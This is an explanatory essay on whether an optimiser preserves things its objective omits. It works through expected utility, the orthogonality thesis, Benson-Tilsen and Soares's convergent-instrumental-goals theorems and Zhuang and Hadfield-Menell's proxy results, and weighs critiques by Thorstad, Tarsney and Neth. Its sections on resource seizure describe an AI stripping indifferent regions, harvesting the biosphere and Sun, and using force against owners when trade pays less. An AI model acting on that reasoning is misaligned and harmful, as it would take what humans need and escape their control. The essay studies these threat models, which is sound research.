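# Whether a goal-directed optimiser would preserve things its objective does not mention

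## What an objective mentions and what an optimiser values

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial intelligence that values only the number of paperclips in existence. Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contains an early version. Programmers make a mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Philosophers and AI researchers still use the example. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *paperclip maximizer*, the goal suits a thought experiment because nobody is likely to build a machine that has it, and because it stirs much less emotion than a goal such as curing cancer.

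Suppose a forest stands beside the machine's first factory. The machine's goal concerns paperclips and does not mention the trees, the owls or the people who walk there. What happens to the forest? The same question arises for anything a goal omits, and for any agent, machine or not, that pursues a goal single-mindedly. It belongs mostly to decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose. Answering it takes a few exact definitions, because everyday words like "want" and "care about" blur distinctions that the answer depends on.

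### Objectives and expected utility

An agent's objective, or utility function, assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. An outcome here is a whole course of events, not a single moment. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work, defines the paperclip objective as the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. By that measure, a thousand clips that each last a year are worth as much as one clip that lasts a thousand years. The numbers represent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that utility in this sense is distinct from the older notion of utility as a quantity of pleasure. An agent could therefore have a utility function without feeling anything.

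Agents seldom know for certain what their actions will bring about, so they need a rule for weighing chances. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), an essay by a writer on rationality and AI, builds one from four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of available actions, a utility function over the outcomes, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome under each action. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability under that action:

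EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summing over every outcome o

Yudkowsky's example is a person whose sister has pneumonia and who can give her penicillin or not. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not. So:

EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

An optimiser is an agent that chooses the available action with the highest expected utility, which here means giving the penicillin. This is an idealisation. Yudkowsky grants that it is not an efficient way to compute real decisions, and whether real people or AI systems are optimisers is a separate dispute. Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), despite major challenges from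 infinite values, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The paperclip story requires much less than the full theory. On Arbital's account, the agent only needs to prefer, of any two actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

Outcomes have utility, while actions have expected utility. Yudkowsky uses this distinction against the old claim that everyone is secretly selfish. If a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the cynic says she must have valued that choice above the others, or she would not have made it. But this confuses the high expected utility of her action with what she wanted, which was for her son to live, even though she would not be there to enjoy it. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser aims for a world with many paperclips, not for the satisfaction of believing there are many. Choosing an action does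 not show that it values the action either, so it could plant a tree without liking trees.

### Means and ends

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. Something has instrumental value if the agent wants it only because it helps bring about a terminal value. In the penicillin case, the sister's life is a terminal value and the drug has instrumental value. Anyone who came to believe that the injection would kill her would try just as hard to keep it away from her.

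In the bare four-part system, the utility function contains terminal values, but there are no instrumental values because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values appear once the agent represents chains of cause and effect. If some state B regularly leads to a desired state C, the agent can plan with less computation by treating B as a target and looking for an action that leads to B. Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental value is a computational shortcut and is part of the probability function. When an agent's beliefs about causes change, its instrumental values change too, but its utility function does not.

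The shortcut also fails when the regularity it relies on does not hold. Someone who wants to drive to the supermarket needs to get into the car, but does not rip off the door with a steam shovel. An agent does not need a separate terminal value for each useful thing. One that cared only about spreading its genes would still eat, because starving would stop it from spreading them, just as people open car doors to get in without valuing that act for its own sake.

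Suppose the forest cleans the air, clean air keeps the machines running, and the machines make paperclips. The forest, the air and the machines all have instrumental value because they lead to the same paperclips, so adding up their values would count those paperclips three times. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* argues that sums of instrumental values are generally meaningless for this reason.

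Calling something a terminal value describes what an agent values, without implying that the thing is good. Moral philosophers use a related term, intrinsic value, for what is good in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reaches this idea by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good because it brings them pleasure, and eventually the only answer left is that the thing just is good. An optimiser's chain of reasons also ends at something it values for its own sake, but that thing need not be good in itself and could be paperclips, for example.

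### Leaving something out of an objective

Whether an objective mentions forests is not a matter of its wording. An objective that never uses the word may still depend on forests, for instance if it rewards living wood by the tonne. So define an unmentioned feature as a feature of the world whose change, while every mentioned feature stays the same, never alters the value of the objective. In symbols, split each outcome into m, the state of everything the objective mentions, and f, the state of the forest. The forest is unmentioned if

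U(m, f₁) = U(m, f₂) for every m and every pair of forest states f₁ and f₂.

Because of the word "every", an objective that rewards trees only once there are a billion paperclips counts as mentioning the forest, even though the trees don't affect its value before then.

If the forest is unmentioned, the utility of an outcome depends on m alone, and one can write it u(m). Summing over the possible states of the forest then shortens the formula to

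EU(a) = Σ P(m | a) × u(m), summing over every m

with no f left in it. But P(m | a), the probability of getting so many paperclips from a given action, depends on how the world works, and the world has a forest in it. If the trees affect how many clips the factory turns out, they affect this probability and through it the decision. They have no other route.

Suppose the machines need clean air and the forest traps dust from a quarry. The paperclip maximiser can leave the forest standing and make 100 million clips for certain, or it can clear the trees and build a second production line on the land. If it clears them, there is a 70% chance that the dust proves harmless and the factory makes 120 million clips, and a 30% chance that the dust jams the machines and the factory makes 40 million.

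EU(leave) = 100 million

EU(clear) = 0.7 × 120 million + 0.3 × 40 million = 96 million

The machine therefore leaves the forest standing, and an observer might conclude that it likes forests. Then an air filter becomes available that solves the dust problem but takes as much steel as one million paperclips. Clearing the trees and fitting the filter now yields 119 million paperclips, so the machine clears the trees. Its utility function has not changed. The forest had only instrumental value, and it lost that value when the filter could do the same job with a smaller loss of paperclips.

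### Wanting a thing kept, wanting it gone, and indifference

An agent may want the forest kept, want it gone, or be indifferent to it, meaning that it has no preference between the forest's possible states. Preference logic has a compact way to keep these attitudes apart. Brogan proposed in 1919, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates in its entry on preferences, that "good" means better than its negation and "bad" means worse than its negation. Chisholm and Sosa added in 1966 that a state of affairs is indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation. Write F for "the forest stands" and ≻ for "is better than", and compare only worlds that are alike in everything else the objective mentions:

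| Attitude | Ranking | What the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the forest kept | F ≻ not-F | Some paperclips to save it, if the price is low enough |
| Wants the forest gone | not-F ≻ F | Some paperclips to fell it, if the price is low enough |
| Indifferent | neither is better | Nothing either way |

An indifferent agent chooses whichever option yields more expected paperclips, however small the difference. A line that Arbital quotes, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", describes the same attitude towards people. An agent can place no value on the forest for its own sake and still protect it, as the machine in the dust example did.

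Being indifferent to the forest is different from wanting it left as it is. Wanting it left as it is means preferring its present state to the alternatives, and an agent has that preference as an end in itself only if its objective includes something that favours the present state, such as a penalty for change.

People often cannot rank two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. This indecision differs from ranking the two equally, because a small bonus on one side would break a tie but need not resolve the indecision. An optimiser can always compare two outcomes because its utility function gives each a number. If its objective leaves out the forest, it therefore ranks a standing forest and a felled one equally when everything else is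 the same.

### Instrumental rationality and the orthogonality thesis

A person displays instrumental rationality "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Instrumental Rationality*, 2013). Philosophers count many kinds of things as means. Flicking a switch lights a room, playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, and registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it. Vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year, and a forest that keeps dust out of a factory is also a means of this preventive kind.

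None of this tests the ends themselves. The same entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Intending to press the button fits his desire and belief perfectly, but philosophers who ground reasons in what is valuable would deny that he ought to press it. Joseph Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005) starts from the similar thought that people who neglect the means to their ends are irrational in the same way whether those ends are worthless or worthy. Raz goes on to deny that instrumental rationality is a distinct form of rationality. The fit between means and ends is what matters for predicting what an optimiser will do.

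The classic source for this picture is David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason discovers which causes lead to which effects but cannot by itself move anyone to act. Learning that a cause and an effect are connected gives no motive to someone who cares about neither. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A passion can be unreasonable, in his view, only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or if the person chooses means that will not reach the end. If neither mistake is present, preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Hume also anticipated the point about the air filter, arguing that people want a means only because they believe it will produce the effect they want, and become indifferent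 to it once they find that belief false.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed a related claim about possible artificial agents called the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal value. Intelligence and goals can be pictured as perpendicular axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

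The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply any particular goal would be easy to install. The thesis also does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Even if some beliefs can, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a mind superior to ours in every field would also be superior in ethical reasoning.

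Bostrom names several values that people associate with wisdom and that a superintelligence need not share, scientific curiosity and benevolent concern for others among them. Three candidates seem especially likely to come with rationality itself: efficiency, novelty and human experience. They do not start from the same place. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces in its entry on intrinsic value, includes consciousness and "adventure and novelty" but not efficiency, which is more naturally a means. (Wild nature is missing too, so the forest has no place on it.)

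An optimiser could value efficiency, novelty or human experience as an end, if its objective contains a term for it, or as a means, if it helps achieve the objective. An optimiser whose objective is paperclips alone cannot, by definition, value any of the three as an end. It would value each one only if, and only for as long as, it led to more paperclips.

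## Why indifference to a place does not mean leaving it alone

The paperclip maximiser was indifferent to the forest beside its factory, but it cleared the trees once an air filter could do their job. That was a single invented case with convenient numbers, and it may be unusual. An agent with no stake in a place might mostly ignore it and work elsewhere.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a small mathematical model to work out when that guess fails. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They warn that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the conclusion obvious. That's fair, but the model's simplicity also makes it easy to see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

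### A universe of regions

The model's universe consists of n regions. At each time-step, region i is in state sᵢ and the agent picks an action aᵢ for it. The region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides freely among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on what it has sent there. An action can use up resources, give them back or yield new ones. Resources include energy, matter, machines and know-how. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel, for instance, by giving the agent's actions no effect in distant regions until it has obtained and used the resources the journey requires. The agent can always do nothing in a region, and this needs no resources.

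The objective is a sum with one term for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

U depends only on the final state of the universe. A strategy specifies every action and resource allocation from the first step to the last, and it is feasible if the rules and available resources allow it. The agent knows exactly which final state each strategy would produce, so it picks a feasible strategy with the highest U without having to weigh probabilities.

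The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region is in. This applies the earlier definition of an unmentioned feature to a whole place. If the forest fills region i, the agent's only possible reason to act there is to get resources for use in other regions.

### Cheap lunches and free lunches

A null action is one that yields the agent no new resources, whatever it does to the region where it is taken. Burning down a forest for no purpose is a null action, even though it destroys the forest. Gathering fallen branches barely changes the forest but is non-null, because the agent gains fuel.

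An action preserves resources if the agent gets back at least everything it put in. A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null. The agent may need to borrow resources to start it. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources.

Solar panels are the illustration that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give of a cheap lunch, since building them takes a lot of energy and they later pay it back. Taken literally, the definition is stricter than that. It requires every single action to return all that it borrowed, and a panel that swallows energy this year and repays it over the next five would fail. (A looser definition would have to keep track of when the loan falls due, but the reasoning would go much the same way.)

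A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan leaves idle.

### The three theorems

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and the region offers a cheap lunch compatible with some optimal strategy, meaning a feasible strategy that no other beats. According to Theorem 1, at least one optimal strategy then includes a non-null action in region i. To see why, take an optimal strategy b that gets nothing out of the region, and let c be the same strategy with the cheap lunch added. The lunch borrows only what b left idle, so every other region ends up exactly as before, and region i is worth the same whatever happens to it. Hence

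U(c) = U(b)

and c is optimal too. A free lunch borrows nothing, so it is compatible with every strategy.

This is only a tie, so the agent might or might not take the free lunch. Still, proving that an indifferent agent will keep out of a region would at least require showing that every plan there uses more resources than it returns.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. Let u be the highest value the agent can reach outside region i without drawing anything from it. The first condition is that there is a better plan b for the outside, with U(b) > u, that needs extra resources. The second is that region i offers a cheap lunch c that is compatible with b and whose surplus covers what b needs at every step.

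The proof compares two strategies. Let d be the combination of c inside the region and b outside it. This is feasible, because the surplus from c supplies b, and c borrows only what b leaves idle. Now let e be any strategy whose actions in region i are all null. Those actions brought in nothing new, so the agent could have carried out the rest of e without region i, simply by leaving idle whatever e sent there. The outside part of e is therefore worth at most u. Region i itself contributes some constant k under both strategies, because the agent is indifferent to it. So

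U(d) = U(b) + k > u + k ≥ U(e)

and e is not optimal. Since e could have been any strategy that gets nothing out of the region, no such strategy is optimal.

The proof uses indifference only once, to make k the same on both sides so that k cancels. Indifference makes the region vulnerable, because if the region's state makes no difference to the objective, using it up can't count against a plan.

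Theorem 3 drops the requirement of complete indifference. Let Δ be the difference between the best and the worst value that Uᵢ can take, which is the most the agent could ever care about what happens in the region. If

U(b) > u + Δ

then, with the other conditions of Theorem 2 in place, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action there. At worst, d leaves the region in its worst state while e leaves it in its best, and that costs d no more than Δ.

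In the factory example with the air filter, clearing the forest gained the machine 19 million paperclips. The machine would still clear the forest if it also valued the standing trees as much as 10 million paperclips, but it would keep them if it valued them at 25 million.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in a region, permanently turning a 0 or 1 into an X and releasing one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its objective counts the ones at the end, with a weight wᵢ ≥ 0 for each region. The agent is indifferent to any region with weight zero.

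This example has two regions of three bits each. The ignored region contains 1 0 1 and has weight zero, while the other contains 0 0 0 and has weight one. The agent starts with no energy. The table shows the best result it can achieve.

| Bits the agent burns in the ignored region | Most ones it can end up with in the other region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |

If the optimiser leaves the ignored region alone, it has to burn one of its own zeros to flip another, and the third stays a zero. One unit of energy from the ignored region lets it flip one zero and then burn a second to flip the third. Two units let it flip two zeros, but the last stays a zero. With three units it can get all three ones in four steps, by burning one bit at a time and spending the energy a step later. In the terms of Theorem 2, u is 1 and U(b) is 3. Burning a bit requires no energy, so it is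 a free lunch.

The ignored region ends as X X X. The agent had no preference about the original pattern, 1 0 1, but that pattern is now gone, even if it mattered to somebody.

The result holds more generally. As long as the regions outside the ignored one contain at least m zeros to begin with, every optimal strategy burns all of the ignored region's bits or all but one. Suppose an optimal strategy left two of them unburnt. If a zero remains elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two and flip that zero, which is an improvement. If no zero remains, the ignored region cannot have supplied enough energy to flip all the original ones, so the agent must have burnt a bit elsewhere. It could have burnt the first spare bit in place of that one, and then burnt the second to make sure the rescued bit is a 1. Either way the strategy was not optimal after all. (The exception for one bit is real.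 If there were a fourth zero outside, burning two bits and burning three would tie.)

Caring about the region changes what the agent does there but does not make the agent preserve it. Suppose the formerly ignored region reads 1 0 0, and each 1 in it now counts five times as much as a 1 elsewhere. The other region reads 0 0 0. The agent burns two zeros from the other region and uses the energy to turn 1 0 0 into 1 1 1, so the favoured region gains energy but loses its old pattern. For any positive weight, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in a region, since the agent could burn one of two remaining zeros to flip the other. As a region's weight rises, it goes from being mostly burned for fuel to being mostly turned into ones.

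Benson-Tilsen and Soares suppose that humans live in the region. They argue that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and that a powerful maximiser pushes the world to an extreme that is unlikely to satisfy those preferences. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), objects that the theorems do not establish these claims about human preferences and take the weights as given. Designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it.

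That is right about the direction of flow, but the region that changed from 1 0 0 to 1 1 1 already had a large weight, and anybody there who liked the original pattern still lost it. Its inhabitants would need an objective that rewards the things they value, and the model does not cover how likely designers are to produce one.

### Are there enough resources elsewhere?

One objection is that a powerful agent might not bother with Earth, because Earth is a minute part of the universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer a version of this objection from Tipler, a mathematical physicist. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) argued that humans are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, whereas AIs will have the whole universe to expand into and will leave Earth behind. Tipler compared this to humanity's departure from the East African Rift Valley, which almost everyone has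 left and to which, Tipler suggested, nobody wants to return. Millions of people still live and farm there, however. Tipler also allowed that AIs might take Mars apart.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that it may well be easier to cool computers in space and to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt. But the agent can take resources from both the asteroids and the Earth. To show that it would leave the Earth alone, one has to show that taking the Earth's resources as well would make the agent worse off. In Theorem 2, u already includes everything the agent can get elsewhere, however plentiful it is. The agent's choice depends on whether resources from region i would raise the total above u. Soares makes the same reply more bluntly in a later essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, in which the AI simply harvests both the Sun and the biosphere.

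According to the 2016 paper, a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules a day from sunlight and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Both figures come from Freitas (2000), a study of whether self-replicating nanorobots could consume the biosphere. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* estimates that each square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, with about 10⁷ joules of recoverable energy per kilogram. Its sunlight figure is the most that visible light would supply over a cloudless eight-hour day. The living matter on a square metre therefore holds about 28 kilowatt-hours, or roughly ten days' worth of sunlight. An agent that stayed for more than a fortnight would get more energy from sunlight than from the trees, and might clear them mainly to reach the light.

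These are gross figures, but the argument depends on the net energy left after extraction. Freitas assumed that nanorobots would use about 100 million joules per kilogram for chemical transformations, ten times the energy in a kilogram of living matter. By that method, turning a forest into machinery would take more energy than it released, though the agent might still want the carbon. Burning wood for heat does yield a surplus. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not calculate how much energy extraction would take. They argue that since humans already readily get an energy surplus from the Earth, a more capable agent should too. That inference seems reasonable for an agent already on Earth, but weaker for one that would have to return from the asteroid belt.

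A tiny gain would still be enough. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with energy collectors. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers a fraction of the sky equal to

(Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

so leaving a gap to keep the Earth lit would cost the AI that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is about 77 dollars, and Arnault does not give 77 dollars to whoever asks just because he would hardly notice. Theorem 2 has no minimum gain either. Theorem 3 shows the other side of this, because a small gain takes only a small amount of concern to outweigh it, and a commenter on Soares's essay guesses that killing humans would add between a billionth and a trillionth to an AI's resources.

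The objection holds for some agents. Suppose the outside region in the Bit Universe already reads 1 1 1. The agent can't improve on that, so burning the ignored region and leaving it alone are equally good. Theorem 1 still applies but Theorem 2 does not. To rule such cases out, Yudkowsky assumes that some part of the agent's objective can always be satisfied a little better with one more unit of energy. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible meets this condition. An agent that wanted exactly a hundred paperclips, and knew it had them, would have no further use for the forest or the Sun.

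### Neighbours, rivals and the final state

*But why would the AI kill us?* also describes a case that the model cannot represent, in which an AI encloses the Sun and the Earth freezes, even if the AI takes nothing from the Earth. In the model, a region changes only through the agent's actions there, and one region affects another only by supplying the agent with resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares keep the regions separate so that they can describe an agent with instrumental but no terminal values over one part of the universe. They concede that this is not entirely realistic, because physics has no built-in borders.

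The frozen Earth example suggests that treating regions as independent makes an indifferent agent look safer than it would be. The dust-trapping forest shows the opposite error, where an agent looks more dangerous than it would be, since the machine kept the trees for a purpose other than extracting resources from them.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the theorems rest on particular rules for how regions evolve and how resources generate more resources, so they can give only limited support to claims about a wide range of situations. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, most later theorems about power-seeking build instead on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which concerns what most possible goals have in common.

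The agent in the regional model is also close to omniscient. It finds the best feasible strategy, however long a real search would take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that practical algorithms have to use heuristics and might never find the plan that strips a region. They still expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser to strip it if it could work out how.

In the model universe, other agents exist only as part of the regions they occupy, and the maximiser can predict how they will react. The maximiser is outside the universe, so nobody can switch it off unless the modeller adds a special rule for that. In a real forest, well-armed owners might be able to make taking their resources not worthwhile. The agent could also get resources by trading with them, but it would do so only while trade yielded more than force.

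The model values a history only by its final state. An agent could therefore wreck a region it cares about and lose no value, provided it put everything back by the last step. It could also leave an ignored region untouched for a long time, since the theorems establish only that it takes something at some point. Arbital's paperclip maximiser, which counts how long each clip lasts, fits this model only if some region's state includes a running total. Thorstad changes the model to add up value over every time-step, which would make the timing matter.

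### Taking something and taking everything

A non-null action need not damage anything. In the earlier example of the forest that traps dust, we can treat clean air as a resource that the forest supplies at every step while it stands. Doing nothing there then yields a resource, so it is a non-null action by the paper's definition. An agent that never touched a tree would therefore satisfy the conclusion of Theorem 2.

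Benson-Tilsen and Soares say in their introduction that rational agents will tend to "seize all available resources", a stronger claim than their theorems prove. The second and third theorems compare plans that take something from a region with plans that take nothing, but do not compare taking a little with taking a lot. One can extend the argument by asking, at each stage, whether taking more would improve the best result elsewhere. In the toy Bit Universe, this leads to near-total destruction of the region, but that result also depends on that world's rules, under which burning bits is the only source of energy and the last bit yields as much as the first.

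In a related objection, Thorstad finds it plausible but unsurprising that agents who care nothing for humans would not treat them well. Thorstad cares little for the welfare of coffee beans, for example, and grinds them every morning. Moving some resources from one place to another is ordinary and often right. A transfer large enough to disempower humanity permanently would be alarming, but the theorems do not show that one is likely. This is a fair reading of what Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved. However, it offers little reassurance about an agent that is indifferent, because such an agent has no reason of its own to stop at a modest transfer.

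How much an indifferent agent takes then depends on the place. Suppose a full-grown forest holds 100,000 tonnes of timber and replaces 5,000 tonnes a year if someone thins it by that amount, and suppose the land has no better use. An agent that needs as much timber as possible over fifty years, and can wait for it, would thin the forest every year and then fell the rest while there is still time to use the wood. The thinning alone would yield 250,000 tonnes, compared with 100,000 from felling everything at once, so the forest would still be standing and well kept in the thirtieth year.

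## What happens to values left out of the objective

In the regional model, an optimiser will often take something from a place it is indifferent to, but the model does not determine how much. Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, suggested in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that it will often take everything. He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

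Optimisation often leads to extreme solutions. If the objective and the limits on it are all linear, and a best solution exists, then at least one best solution lies at a corner of the region the limits allow. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this theorem of linear programming alongside Russell's remark. Russell wrote "often", which leaves open which cases his remark covers. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved something close to it within a model they built.

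### A proxy that covers only some values

In the model, a person hands the world over to a robot. The state of the world, s, is a list of L features, and the person's true value U(s) rises whenever one feature rises and the rest stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous cost function that rises with every feature. Each feature also has a lower bound.

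The person cares about too many things to list, so the robot gets a proxy, which is its only connection to U. The proxy is a simpler objective that depends on fewer than L of the features and increases with each of those. The other features are unmentioned in the sense defined earlier. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and in the long run brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value.

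Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility U is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy made of revenue and engagement.

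Suppose, for example, that the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and that no feature can go below zero. Revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a true value of 16. The system first uses the spare attention, then reduces diversity and well-being to raise revenue and engagement further. This at first increases true value, which peaks at 20 when all four features are at 5. But the proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.07 each. Diversity and well-being are then at zero, and true value has fallen to 14.1.

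### The swap argument

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, if the robot's path settles on a final state, every feature the objective does not mention is at its lower bound in that state.

Suppose the final state s* had an unmentioned feature k above its lower bound. Lowering k slightly would reduce the cost, because cost increases with every feature. The proxy would stay the same because it doesn't depend on k. Since the cost function is continuous, some mentioned feature j could then be raised slightly while keeping the state feasible. The resulting state s′ would have a higher proxy value than s*, so s* did not maximise the proxy and the robot would not have settled on it.

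The robot can make the same swap at every level of k above the lower bound, so it has no reason to stop partway. The regional model had no such result because it lacked the stronger assumption that every bit of every feature uses up resources that could instead go to a feature the objective mentions. The forest that the agent thinned for fifty years did not meet this assumption, because felling it early would have meant less timber.

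The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, applies the theorem to people as well as machines. A university department that uses its publication count as a measure of research success may do better research at first, but because time is short, its members eventually flood the journals with variations of the same paper. Neth points out that the proof puts conditions only on the proxy, not on true value, so it also covers a proxy that nobody values in itself and that people chose because it used to correlate with something they do value. The swap helps explain why such correlations break down under pressure, since an optimiser can raise one of two correlated things by using up the other.

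The theorem describes where the process ends but not how quickly it gets there, so the department might retire before its research became worthless. Reaching the lower bound also isn't necessarily bad. In an example from Neth, two features share a limit of x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. If neither feature can fall below zero, the optimiser ends with y = 5 and x = 0. This also maximises true value, because each unit of x takes the place of a unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

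### How bad the result can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows when leaving something out of the objective can make true value arbitrarily low. Ignoring the lower bounds for the moment, the condition is that for every level of true value u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and true value of at least u is compact. Compact means that the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. A big enough change to the world in any direction therefore either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or pushes true value below u.

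This condition holds exactly when, for every proxy that omits something, every unmentioned feature k and every level u, optimising the proxy eventually brings true value down to u or less, provided the lower bound of k is low enough.

The proof that compactness leads to loss also uses a swap. Among the feasible states with a true value of at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy value. If the lower bound of k leaves room, lowering k from there and raising a mentioned feature gives a feasible state with an even higher proxy value, which must therefore have a true value below u. The robot moves toward the highest proxy values, which are all in states with a true value below u.

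Diminishing returns usually make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true value gained from a small increase in the feature, divided by the increase in cost. Suppose that true value and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, and that a feature's marginal cost never drops below some positive amount. Then the set is compact if each feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature grows, and tends to zero. An optimiser that raises one feature for ever has to lower another for ever, and at some point the exchange stops being worthwhile.

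Neth's main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. True value is x + y and the limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each further unit of happiness takes twice the resources of the one before. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, with a true value of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, wherever the process starts. The table assumes that the optimiser uses spare resources before it lowers beauty.

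| Starting point (x, y) | True value at the start | Highest true value on the way | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

A world that starts at (3, 3) ends up worse than it began, while one that starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better, even though it has lost all its beauty.

The loss in the second case is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −2 (outright ugliness, perhaps), the optimiser would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.30, and true value would end at 2.30. With a lower bound of −10, true value would end at about −5.68, while happiness would still be only 4.32. Because its objective leaves out beauty, the optimiser keeps giving it up however small the gain in happiness becomes.

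### Two replacements for compactness

One of Neth's two objections to relying on compactness is that it guarantees too little. The happiness example satisfies the condition, yet the optimiser that starts from (2, 2) does no harm on balance. The theorem covers only what would happen if some lower bound were low enough, and actual lower bounds may not be.

The other is that compactness excludes too much, because it rules out any true value function that has a worst possible level. If no state is worth less than u, then every affordable state is worth at least u, and the affordable states stretch downwards without limit once we ignore the lower bounds. But proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth puts x + y through an S-shaped function,

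1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which keeps all values between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking of states as it was. The set is no longer compact. The optimiser still ends up with happiness and no beauty, though, and that is still worse than (3, 3).

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Proxy optimisation takes all the unmentioned features to their lower bounds, so under this condition it must end in a state worse than the best feasible one, though not necessarily worse than today's.

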